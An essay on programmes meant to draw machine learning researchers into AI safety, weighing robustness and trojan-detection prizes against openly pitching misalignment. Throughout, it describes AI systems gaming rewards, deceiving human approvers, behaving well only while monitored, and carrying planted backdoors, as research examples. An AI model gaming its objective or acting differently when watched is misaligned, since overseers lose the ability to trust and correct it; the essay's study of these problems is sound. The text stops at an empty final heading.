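# Machine learning safety courses, prizes and workshops as a route into alignment research

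## What the programmes are and what counts as success

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most people who work in it have no connection with AI safety, a much smaller field that studies the harm AI systems may do and how to prevent it. Since about 2016, several organisations have tried to draw machine learning researchers into AI safety. Their courses, prize competitions and conference workshops have mostly presented technical problems that these researchers already recognised, such as models that fail on strange inputs or carry hidden faults. Much of this effort is driven by concern about one danger in particular, misalignment.

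### Misalignment and the four areas of ML safety

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that steered a boat in a racing video game. The program learned by reinforcement, which means that it tried actions and came to repeat those that earned reward. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The program was working as built, but the score rewarded behaviour the designers did not want. This is harmless in a game, but less so in a system that acts in the world and is capable enough to hide what it is doing. The paper also describes how a system that learns from human approval might come to deceive the people who approve, without any malice, because deception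 may earn it more reward.

"ML safety", as they define it, is a good deal wider than this. It takes in any machine learning research that aims to make the technology's adoption more beneficial, with the emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They divide it into four areas:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand attackers and unusual events. A malware author, for example, may alter a file until a neural network that screens for malware lets it through, and robustness research tries to stop that from working.
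- Monitoring covers ways of spotting hazards, including anomaly detection (recognising inputs or behaviour unlike what is expected) and the search for trojans, hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. A face-recognition lock with a trojan might open for anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery.
- Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even where those values are hard to write down. One example is a recommender system that serves its users' wellbeing and not just their clicks.
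- Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers in the surroundings of AI systems, for instance by detecting cyberattacks on the computers that run them.

Only one of the four is called "alignment", but the others also include work on misalignment. For example, an anomaly detector might catch a model that is gaming its objective. But a researcher could also spend a whole career on robustness without studying unintended goals. Any count of people who "moved into ML safety" therefore combines those who work on misalignment with those who don't.

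The paper's forerunner, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), listed five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (a side effect) or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The other problems were overseeing a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. Amodei and colleagues thought it usually more productive to discuss accidents as practical issues with current techniques than through extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and the recruiting programmes take much the same approach.

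### Courses, competitions and workshops

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit whose chief executive, Dan Hendrycks, was the first author of *Unsolved Problems*. Its *CAIS Field Building* covers programmes it has run, including an online course, student scholarships, free use of a computing cluster, several competitions and a workshop.

Courses are for students, and they require more of participants than prizes or workshops do. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* describes CAIS's plan for its summer 2022 course, a nine-week paid programme for undergraduates. Applicants had to confirm that they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week. In *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, Woodside, who managed the programme, reports that students received a $4,500 stipend and studied machine learning, deep learning and ML safety. They completed programming assignments, critiqued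 published papers and read arguments about catastrophic risk. CAIS advertised the course on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where AI risk was already discussed at length. Woodside describes the students with no background in effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good) as a small group. Most of the students were therefore quite different from mainstream ML researchers, meaning people who publish or work in machine learning and had no prior tie to the AI safety community.

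Competitions attract people who already have the skills. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants had to predict which neural networks in a collection contained trojans. NeurIPS's *The Trojan Detection Challenge* reports that the collection held more than 6,000 networks. Entrants could submit five sets of predictions a day during development, but only five in total for the test that decided the prizes. Winning took technical skill and time but no knowledge of misalignment, because the organisers scored only the predictions.

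Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These conferences host independently organised workshops on narrower subjects, where researchers present papers that the organisers have accepted. The announcement *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) and engaged with existing arguments about it. To compete seriously for the second half, a researcher had to read about existential risk.

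It helps to distinguish contenders, who submit a paper or an entry, from attendees, who only come to the event. People at a social are attendees. NeurIPS described the ML Safety social at its 2022 conference as a semi-structured gathering for people interested in AI safety or already working on it, so some attendees would not have needed recruiting.

The main cases from 2016 to 2026 are these:

- 2016–17: Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, invited papers for "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in June 2016. A second edition followed at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called, and a third at ICML in 2017. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers at the NIPS edition, which CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, co-sponsored in order to "embed safety in the wider field".
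- 2019: the organisers of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* presented faults in current systems together with those that more advanced systems might make worse.
- Summer 2022: CAIS ran ML Safety Scholars.
- July to November 2022: the Trojan Detection Challenge offered $50,000. The listing in *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* shows 175 participants for its detection track, and a further edition in 2023 that added red teaming, in which entrants try to provoke bad behaviour from a model.
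- Late 2022: the ML Safety Workshop and the social took place at NeurIPS. Around the same time the ML Safety Newsletter advertised prizes of $625,000 for machine forecasting of world events, $100,000 for models that recognise moral ambiguity, and $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow.
- April 2025: CAIS announced the winners of SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for new benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners.
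- December 2025 and July 2026: FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, held two events in a series that names its concern with advanced AI openly. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) drew more than 300 researchers, and the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together academics and people from industry.
- November 2026: a new nonprofit plans the first workshop on the safety of robot models at CoRL, a robotics conference, with a call for papers from Haon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*.

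Machine learning conferences now also include safety in their ordinary workshop programmes. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists 44 workshops chosen from 247 proposals, including workshops on the safety and security of AI agents, technical AI governance and mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). For December 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, including several on interpretability and on verifying agents (NeurIPS, 2026). Researchers in 2026 have plenty of encouragement to take up safety topics, so it is harder than it was in 2016 to credit any single programme when one of them does.

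### From taking part to changing field

For the strategy to produce work on misalignment, a researcher must take part, learn of the wider concern through the programme, change topic, and stay with the new topic after the prize money or stipend has gone. A competition entrant may never learn of the wider concern. Conversion is a lasting move from other research to misalignment-relevant work. The strategy also requires that the researcher would not have made this move anyway. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it.

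Suppose a programme attracts 200 mainstream researchers. The shares in the table are invented, and each applies to the people remaining from the row above.

| Step | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Take part | – | 200 |
| Learn of the wider concern | 50% | 100 |
| Change topic | 10% | 10 |
| Are still on it two years later | 60% | 6 |
| Would not have moved anyway | 50% | 3 |

Multiplying these shares gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 people, or 1.5% of participants. None of the shares is especially pessimistic, and one researcher in ten changing topic would be a striking result. If the programme cost $100,000, an organiser who stopped counting at the third row would report $10,000 per new researcher, while the last row implies about $33,000.

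Because the steps multiply, an error in any one of them carries through to the answer. If 90% of the six would have moved anyway, the programme gained 0.6 of a researcher. If instead 120 of the 200 already belonged to the safety community, only 80 could be converted, and the original shares give 1.2 researchers.

The last share is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what participants would have done if they had not taken part. There is reason to suspect that it is often low, since the people most likely to change topic after a safety workshop are those who came because the subject already interested them, and they are also the most likely to have reached it another way. An estimate needs a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.

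### Four outcomes, and a test for papers

Organisers can measure several things after a programme, and it is easy to take one for another.

Satisfaction is whether participants liked the programme and found it useful, but a student can enjoy ten weeks of deep learning and go on to work on advertising. Changed opinion is a better measure of success, though plenty of people believe that a problem is important and leave it to others. Stated career plans are better still, but it is easy to give the answer that the organisers plainly hope for, particularly at the end of a paid course, and a student may have had the same plan on arrival. Woodside's exit survey of the ML Safety Scholars covered satisfaction, opinion and plans, and he wrote that the "real test" would come when CAIS asked the students later what they were doing.

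Only later research counts as evidence of conversion, meaning papers, funded projects or a research job on misalignment some time after the programme ended. Somebody who writes a trojan detector to win a prize has taken the first step towards conversion by participating, but the entry itself is not evidence of it. Estimating the programme's counterfactual effect also requires a comparison group.

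Misalignment-relevant work is research that aims to prevent, detect or correct unintended goals in AI systems, for example work on deception, reward hacking or the oversight of capable systems. A workable test is whether the failure addressed in a paper's experiments would still involve a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended if no outsider were attacking it. The test relies on the experiments because almost any author can add a sentence about long-term safety to an introduction.

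Two SafeBench winners are easy to classify. Poser built 324 pairs of language models, one of each pair consistently aligned and the other deceptively misaligned, to find out whether researchers could tell the two apart by their internal workings. This work passes the test. CVE-Bench measured how well AI agents exploit known weaknesses in web applications. That is important for security but fails the test, because an agent that breaks into a website on request is doing what its user intended.

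BackdoorLLM, another winner, is a borderline case. It benchmarks attacks that plant hidden behaviour in language models. These failures require an attacker, so on a strict reading it does not count. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that researchers deliberately implant hidden behaviour to test whether their detection methods would find hidden behaviour that arises unintentionally. A paper that used planted trojans this way, as stand-ins for goals a model had picked up in training, would count.

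Research on the robustness of reward functions is the other borderline case, and unlike the first, it counts. Some systems learn from a neural network that scores their behaviour, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system trained to maximise the score has an incentive to find and exploit the network's errors. The technique may be ordinary adversarial robustness, the study of inputs chosen to make a model fail, but the paper counts because the inputs are chosen by the system in training rather than by an outsider, as in the boat race.

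Reasonable people will disagree about which papers to count, especially those on trojans. Counting all trojan research produces more conversions from the same list of publications, so a fair count would give figures both with and without the borderline papers.

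## The case for recruiting with robustness and monitoring problems

Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for machine learning researchers, as he explained in a 2021 comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He thought the many problems it listed would take thousands of people to deal with, far more than the small community around effective altruism could supply. He wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety.

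He wrote that research agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not win over enough of the field in time. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He added that researchers who ignored the risks of existing systems would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. So he would try "winning them over with interesting problems" and making safety work a source of prestige, rather than persuading them with philosophical arguments about alignment.

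According to the comment, people already in AI safety should stop looking down on those who study problems that matter both now and later, such as adversarial attacks, and should welcome excellent researchers who have no interest in effective altruism or its internet forums.

Courses and workshops could not convert a third of the field one person at a time. Reaching that target would require supervisors to suggest safety work, reviewers to respect it and employers to hire for it. The target also covers safety in the broad sense, so the field could reach it with very few people working on misalignment.

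The appendix to *Unsolved Problems* outlines a short, similarly broad strategy for the community that doesn't require any particular researcher to change field. Hendrycks and colleagues propose training people who can build safety measures into advanced systems, maintaining a research community, establishing shared protocols such as red teaming, and forming partnerships between universities, companies and governments.

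### What the 2021 paper left unsaid

The paper avoided the term "AGI" and mostly hinted at existential risk or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks said that most academics and many researchers in industry would not consider research exclusively about AGI, and he did not want them to stop reading on the first page. He also left out a long discussion of how anomaly detection might catch deceptive AI systems, though he would have enjoyed writing it.

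*Unsolved Problems* restates at least one alignment concern in terms of systems theory. Safety researchers worry that a system may acquire goals in training that differ from the objective its developers set. In the paper's version, when a system breaks a task into parts, the goals of the parts can displace the goal of the whole. Hendrycks expected most readers to find that version more convincing.

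Although the discreet wording made it easier to get people to take part, it obscured the programme's ultimate purpose. Someone who took up adversarial robustness after reading the paper might never learn why its authors thought the subject so important.

Hendrycks soon wrote more openly about catastrophic risk elsewhere. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for readers who already cared about existential risk. The fifth post returns to the problems and explains how work on each might help prevent a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Risks from AI* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) then gave an overview of the dangers. A researcher recruited by the 2021 paper would still have had to come across one of these works to see the concern about catastrophe stated so openly.

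### The claimed links to misalignment

Hendrycks and Woodside rate each problem from one to three on importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress more effort would bring). The table gives their ratings for three of the problems used in recruiting and, for comparison, two that concern misalignment directly.

| Problem | Claimed link to misalignment | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
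|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Leaves a system fewer errors to exploit in the network that scores its behaviour | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | Could reveal a system that is gaming its objective or deceiving people | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Trojans | Methods for finding planted behaviour might find behaviour that a system hides of its own accord | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | Operators could ask a system about its plans and trust the answer | 3 | 3 | 2 |
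| Power-averseness | A system that avoids gaining power is easier to shut down and correct | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Honesty and power-averseness do at least as well as the recruiting problems in every column. Based on the ratings alone, a new researcher should study honesty rather than adversarial robustness, so the argument for starting with robustness must rest on something else. One of the post's reasons for studying robustness is that it is useful for building the safety community. If robustness turned out to be poor at recruiting, it would lose that part of its justification.

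Adversarial robustness appeals to mainstream researchers because it is an established subject, but that also gives it the lowest score for neglectedness. One paper in the area already had more than 10,000 citations in 2022, compared with slightly more than 1,000 for the most cited paper on anomaly detection. Many of the people a robustness prize attracts would have studied robustness anyway.

Hendrycks and colleagues' partial answer is that newcomers may achieve more on a popular problem with well-defined tasks than on one where nobody yet knows how to proceed. That is plausible for beginners but less clearly true of experienced researchers. Their post also describes one version of the honesty problem as "a very easy sell" to the machine learning community, so a problem can evidently attract researchers and still concern misalignment.

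### How robustness might prevent proxy gaming

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a developer's actual goal. A system games the proxy when it scores well without achieving that goal, as the boat did with its points. A language model can do the same. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

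Reward models make mistakes. A reward model's score can be treated as an answer's true value plus an error. In an invented example, an honest answer has a true value of 8 and no error, while a confident falsehood has a true value of 2 and an error of +7 because it sounds expert. The reward model gives the honest answer 8 and the falsehood 9, so training pushes the language model towards the falsehood.

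This process works much like an adversarial attack, though no outsider is involved. An attacker adjusts an image until a classifier gets it wrong, and training adjusts a language model until it produces whatever the reward model overrates. The longer training continues, the more likely it is to find errors that were too rare to show up in ordinary tests. If robustness research could cut the error from +7 to +3, the falsehood would score only 5 and the honest answer would score higher. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that if gaming the reward model is difficult enough, the system may have to pursue the real objective to get a high score.

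Researchers can study this in an ordinary laboratory. In the workshop talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks describes an experiment in which researchers train a good reward model on human comparisons and treat its ratings as the truth. They use this "gold" model to label new comparisons, then train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. Next, they train a system to score highly on the proxy and score its behaviour with both models. If the two scores diverge, the system is probably exploiting the proxy's mistakes. A robustness specialist would have most of the skills needed for this experiment, and the work would count as relevant to misalignment.

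When Hendrycks made his case, most research on adversarial robustness was some distance from the problem of proxy gaming. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged, it largely concerned attackers who could change an input only slightly, and they urged researchers to study a broader range of attacks. The 2022 post defends work on images on the grounds that attacks on image models were the strongest available and so best showed what a powerful optimiser might do. But it also lists the criticism that robustness research on images and on text seemed to share little knowledge. The link to proxy gaming is sound in principle, but how much a typical robustness paper contributes is an empirical question.

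### How planted behaviour might stand in for deception

The link between trojans and misalignment depends on a scenario that safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people are monitoring it and could stop it, then pursues other goals when they no longer can. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example to show that this need not take great cunning. In an evolution experiment, digital organisms, which are very simple programs, came to detect when they were being monitored and "play dead", then behaved differently once the monitoring was over.

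People who want to practise finding hidden behaviour need models known to contain it, and planting trojans provides them. One team plants trojans in some of a set of networks. The altered networks still pass the usual tests because those tests don't include the triggers that activate the trojans. A second team then tries to tell the altered networks from the clean ones. The first team responds by making its trojans harder to find, the second improves its detector, and anyone can check the score. The Trojan Detection Challenge turned this kind of exercise into a public contest.

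In the talk, Hendrycks calls trojans a microcosm, a small present-day version of the larger problem. He argues that if researchers can't find the trojans that people plant, they won't be able to find those that a very smart AI might have. This is a good argument, but a detector could find every planted trojan and still miss a goal that arose in training, because the two might take quite different forms inside the network. Hendrycks and Woodside list this among the criticisms, along with the fact that trojans at the time mostly made a classifier give the wrong label.

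An advantage of anomaly detection is that nobody has to specify the bad behaviour beforehand. In one study that the talk describes, developers rewarded a system for its mean velocity. Small models behaved as intended, but larger ones began to game the measure, and the researchers tried to catch this with anomaly detectors. A detector that detected the change could alert a person or make the system act more cautiously. It would have to do so early, because a warning is of little use once nobody can stop the system.

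### Small problems and shared tests

The strategy also reflects a view of how machine learning makes progress. Researchers usually approach a big problem through a smaller one that resembles it, agreeing on a benchmark and then trying to beat one another's scores. Image classification was one of these smaller problems for years. Few of the people who worked on it cared much about labelling photographs, but they developed techniques that proved useful for many other kinds of data.

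Benchmarks let researchers compare methods without trusting each other's judgement and detect improvements too small to notice otherwise. They can also draw new researchers into the field. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that good datasets and benchmarks make a goal concrete and can set off large research efforts. A doctoral student can improve a trojan detector within a few months and publish the result, but could fully agree that advanced AI should share human values without knowing what to work on next.

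Supporters of this strategy also want safety research to adopt peer review, because authors must then convince anonymous experts who don't already share their worries. The supporters know that reviewers are fallible. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two committees independently judged a tenth of the submissions, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. But an author who expects criticism from strangers has a reason to run an extra experiment, even if the final verdict is partly luck.

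It may also be worth recruiting researchers long before anyone knows what the most dangerous systems will look like. A new technique can make years of older methods obsolete, but datasets and trained people remain useful.

The strategy's weakness is that a benchmark is only a proxy for the original danger. Researchers can keep pursuing a better score after it has stopped having much to do with that danger, particularly if they never knew about it. Proponents accept that research may drift in this way and that people who care about existential risk must keep it relevant. The plan therefore still requires persuading some people to take that risk seriously. Thousands of robustness researchers may not need an opinion about misalignment, but someone who understands it has to design the benchmarks, review the papers and decide what to fund.

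### Safety without more capability

If thousands of people join a field for its interesting problems, some of them may make AI more powerful while describing their work as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities". Hendrycks gives the example of a researcher who trains a model on ten times as much data, sees its anomaly detection score rise and reports an advance in safety. The score rose because the model became more capable in general, which may make it more dangerous in other ways.

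*X-Risk Analysis* recommends that researchers measure both the safety property and general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test. Suppose that two methods both raise a detection score from 80 to 85, but the first also raises accuracy from 75 to 80, while the second leaves it at 75. The first may have improved detection only by making the model better in general. The second has improved safety relative to capability, which is the kind of progress the paper calls for.

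Work on robustness and monitoring tends to improve safety without advancing general capabilities. A better trojan detector won't help a model write code, and adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. By contrast, Hendrycks and Mazeika are wary of training language models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. A safety researcher might reply that this kind of training gets a model to do what people ask, and that some work on misalignment requires capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require advancing capabilities, and that the rest of the field will advance them anyway.

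Problems whose solutions can't easily make AI more powerful are safer to hand to large numbers of people, which is especially important when recruiting outsiders. A researcher who worries about misalignment may notice that a project is doing more harm than good and drop it, but one who joined for the prize money has less reason to check.

### Benefits without conversions

Hendrycks expected a larger community to reduce the drawbacks of safety methods and make developers more willing to use them. Researchers could contribute to both without caring about misalignment. If a defence made a model 10% less accurate, few companies would adopt it, but more might if a hundred small improvements by different researchers cut the loss to 1%. A handful of people devoted to existential risk could not do all of this incremental work.

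Hendrycks and Mazeika build a more general argument on a formula from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. Managers of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. For AI, alignment research reduces the hazard in the model itself, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. On this view, asking which single area will solve the problem makes little sense, because each can lower the risk that the others leave. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes a similarly broad view and recommends judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits.

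They also argue that it is a mistake to demand a direct link between each paper and a particular disaster, because accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, including rushed schedules, weak incentives and operators who have learned to ignore alarms. They especially emphasize safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety of the people who build a system. They cite a finding from several technologies that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in development. If that holds for AI, what ordinary engineers think is normal matters long before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. If a crisis later forces governments to act, they are likely to use methods that already exist, and anomaly detection might by then be simple and reliable enough to write into regulations.

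The paper was also meant to help authors connect ordinary research with these larger risks. It introduces a shared vocabulary, applies it to anomaly detection at the end of each section, and supplies "X-Risk Sheets" for researchers to analyse their own safety papers. An author might write that a new detector gives operators earlier warning, works alongside other defences and adds little to a system's cost. The NeurIPS workshop later that year offered prizes for the same kind of existential-risk analysis.

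Writing such an analysis could make a robustness researcher think about misalignment for the first time, which the 2021 paper alone might not have done. But the analysis is a weak filter for relevance. Once indirect contributions count, a researcher can claim that almost any robustness paper lowers the cost of a safety feature or improves the culture of the field. The claim that real accidents have diffuse causes may well be right, but researchers can very easily assert diffuse benefits that are hard to measure.

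### What would count as success

The case combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. It is worth deciding in advance what evidence would count against each one. Otherwise, a defender faced with disappointing results on one claim can always switch to another.

Part of the case depends on researchers changing topic. Someone might enter a trojan competition, learn why the organisers care about hidden behaviour, and later start to work on deception. Tracking entrants' later publications against a comparison group would show how often this happens. Hendrycks did not promise in 2021 that researchers would change topic, and a robustness specialist who wins a prize and carries on with robustness would count towards his third of the field. But such changes matter a great deal if the aim is to reduce misalignment, particularly because the strategy needs informed people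 to keep the research on course.

A different claim is that the work is useful whatever its authors believe. The evidence for this would be methods from robustness, anomaly detection or trojan research that have since helped to prevent or detect unintended goals. One good example would show that such help is possible, but not that a prize or workshop led to it.

Finally, if the safety-culture argument is right, norms will shift so that developers adopt safety methods sooner, universities hire people who work on them, and reviewers ask about safety as routinely as accuracy. These changes are observable, but commercial pressure, regulation and highly publicised failures could also cause them, so anyone who simply compared the field before and after the programmes would credit the programmes with too much.

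## The case for recruiting with misalignment itself

Other people who worry about misalignment would recruit by naming it at the start, explaining why it could be disastrous in an advanced system, and working with whoever wants to help. Most of the audience would return to their previous work. The few who stayed would have heard the concern and chosen to work on it, whereas people who enter a robustness competition might never do either.

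A recruiter can make an open pitch without a philosophical argument. They can show a reinforcement learning specialist a model that games its reward, describe what the same fault might do in a more capable system, and suggest an experiment. The pitch is open because the recruiter gives the real reason for the experiment.

### Why a newcomer might never change topic

Suppose a doctoral student wins a prize for a trojan detector. She now has working code, a supervisor who knows the literature and a result that other people cite. Her next paper on trojans might take six months, while a first paper on deception might take eighteen, and she needs publications to get a job. Even if a workshop convinces her that deception matters more, she has strong career reasons to carry on with trojans, and the prize adds to them by improving her reputation in that subject.

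Supporters of the familiar-problem strategy can answer that much of her skill would carry over, and that organisers can choose problems that lead naturally to work on misalignment. But somebody still has to give her a reason to take up that work.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks a similar pull has shaped the whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) he imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter alignment research. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she has made no headway and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges the result. He produces small but tangible results, so he feels he is making progress and funders keep paying him, though it is very hard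 to measure whether his work lowers the risk. Over time, people working on hard problems leave and the field concentrates on easy ones, whether or not those are the right ones.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, reaches the core of the problem, sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, if at all. Usually she doesn't need to, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

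All three of these newcomers already know about misalignment, so if Wentworth is right, pitching it openly won't by itself keep people on the hard problems. He mostly blames student clubs in the effective altruism movement, which he considers the main source of recruits. He thinks the core problems require roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in machine learning doesn't show comparable skill. He would therefore have little enthusiasm for recruiting at NeurIPS with either pitch. He would instead recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the present field.

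Wentworth offers models and impressions rather than data, and assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things. One later reviewer of his post replied that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another found much of the post insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

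Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had made a related complaint two years earlier. He is most concerned about a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but the training that made it behave well does not. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), he wrote that most new people in alignment research ended up with projects that seemed doomed to him, partly because the projects' goals had little overlap with the difficult part of alignment. At worst, he wrote, they did capabilities work with "a thin veneer of alignment research".

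He sorted newcomers' work into plans that miss the problem, research presented as alignment that studies some local quirk of present systems, capabilities work by people who want to "stay near the action", and very few attempts on the hard problems. He endorsed interpretability as an exception and admitted that his impression might be unfair. His standard is severe, since he thought that even training AI systems to be truthful missed the problem, although dishonesty in AI systems is plainly a matter of misalignment.

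Wentworth and Soares complain about people who had already joined the alignment field, and neither compares ways of recruiting. An advocate of the open pitch therefore has to assume that researchers who have never heard the argument will drift further towards convenient problems than those who know it. That is plausible, but the drift could also support the other side. If people's choice of work depends more on the available problems than on their motives, designing a good benchmark for deception may achieve more than explaining why deception matters.

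### How a field might redefine safety

The career argument is about individuals, but a large intake could also change the field. Soares complained that people watered down the term "alignment" by applying it to their studies of present systems. They could then persuade themselves that alignment was easy, since a language model learns to answer moral questions as readily as it learns to explain jokes.

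His post includes an exchange about this kind of work. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, wanted to begin with image classifiers. In his benchmark, a classifier trains on pictures of faces in which the expression always matches a word written on the picture. The benchmark then tests it on pictures in which the two conflict, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". A good classifier should detect that either feature could explain its training labels and query a person about which one matters. Armstrong hoped to extend the method to language models and other systems, so that as a system's model of the world grew more detailed, its goals would adjust to match.

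Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the post, objected that making a classifier cautious and making an AGI safe are different problems, "like building a safe bridge vs. building a safe elevator". He feared the field would mistake success with classifiers for progress on alignment. Armstrong's colleague Rebecca Gorman agreed that aligning AGI was more than a scaled-up version of ordinary robustness. But since nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, she thought researchers had to scale the problem down to something they could study now, and hoped some of the methods would generalise. Soares thought asking people about ambiguous cases was worth implementing, but it gave him little idea how to make a highly capable system pursue any chosen goal.

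Definitions also matter in practice. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, how they judge one another's work and whom the public treats as an expert. Suppose a field has 900 robustness researchers and 100 who work on misalignment, and a conference picks three reviewers at random for each paper. A paper on deception then has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of getting no reviewer who works on misalignment. If reviewers prefer the kind of paper they know how to judge, misalignment research would be at a disadvantage without anyone being hostile to it.

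The paper's own remedy is closer cooperation between people who study harms such as bias and those who study catastrophic risks. A supporter of the broad strategy could also argue that 100 misalignment researchers in a field of 1,000 are better than 50 in a field of 50. This argument holds only if recruiting through robustness produced the other 50. If it didn't, there are still only 50 misalignment researchers, and the rest of the larger field may outvote them.

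### Rogers and Woodside on what recruits should do differently

Morgan Rogers, a reader of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, raised a similar worry at the time in a comment on the series' second post, "A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field". The post described how machine learning makes progress and argued that anyone who hoped to influence the field had to understand it. Rogers asked what readers were supposed to do with this information, and what publishing at NeurIPS would achieve. Rogers wrote that attention to AI safety does not automatically produce progress, or even more hours of work, and took the series to imply that machine learning researchers could make significant progress on safety "without really changing what they're doing".

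Woodside replied that this post was about how research works, and that later ones covered safety techniques. He defended learning from how researchers had advanced capabilities, since far more people had worked on capabilities than on safety. He doubted that mathematical theory would make deep learning safe, because it had mostly failed to improve deep learning. He accepted that usable theory would give firmer guarantees than trial and error. He therefore thought that someone convinced that trial and error could never ensure safety should work on theory despite its poor record, but he was not convinced of this himself.

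Rogers answered that theory had shaped machine learning for decades, and that researchers had dropped it because automated learning made systems more capable, not because it made them safer. Some failures had also appeared in theoretical arguments before anyone saw them in practice. Rogers thought plenty of people already did iterative engineering, so persuading them to care about safety was welcome but would do more good if some of them brought their experience to theory.

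Woodside gave a reasonable defence of empirical methods, but the exchange left open part of Rogers's question, which was what would prompt a researcher to move from image robustness to deception. Researchers can keep the same methods when they join the field and still make that move, but facts about how the machine learning field works do not prompt them to.

### Trust and motives

An organiser who plays down the motive also risks losing researchers' trust. A researcher might enter a trojan competition, look up its organisers and find Hendrycks and Woodside explaining to safety-minded readers why the 2021 paper had not discussed existential risk in full. Some people would see this as ordinary tact, but others might conclude that the organisers had managed them, and be less willing to listen to the argument about misalignment later.

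The organisers can fairly reply that they hid nothing from anyone who looked, because the posts were public and the NeurIPS workshop paid authors to write about existential risk. Scientists also routinely present the same project differently to a funder, a journal and a neighbour.

How outsiders react is less clear. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Richard Ngo, one of them, worried that the movement was too concerned with gaining power, and saw its secrecy as part of the problem. In the interviewer's account, such behaviour had led many outsiders to distrust AI safety deeply. David Krueger thought people in the field were too scared to use language such as "AI might take over", which he considered good for getting attention and expressing the concern clearly. But four others thought some people pushed views that were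 too extreme or too weird, and eight called the field too insular. All 17 accepted to some degree that AI poses an existential risk, so these are insiders' impressions of how outsiders see them.

Motives also affect the many small decisions in a research project that no organiser can supervise. Someone building a test for hidden behaviour can plant triggers that resemble how a deceptive system might act, or triggers that make for a tidy experiment and a quick paper. A researcher who worries about deception has a reason to choose the first kind, even though it is harder. Critics reply that a competition's organisers can set the triggers themselves, so entrants needn't care why those triggers were chosen. But this no longer works once the competition ends and entrants choose their own research tasks.

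### What happened when Gates told researchers plainly

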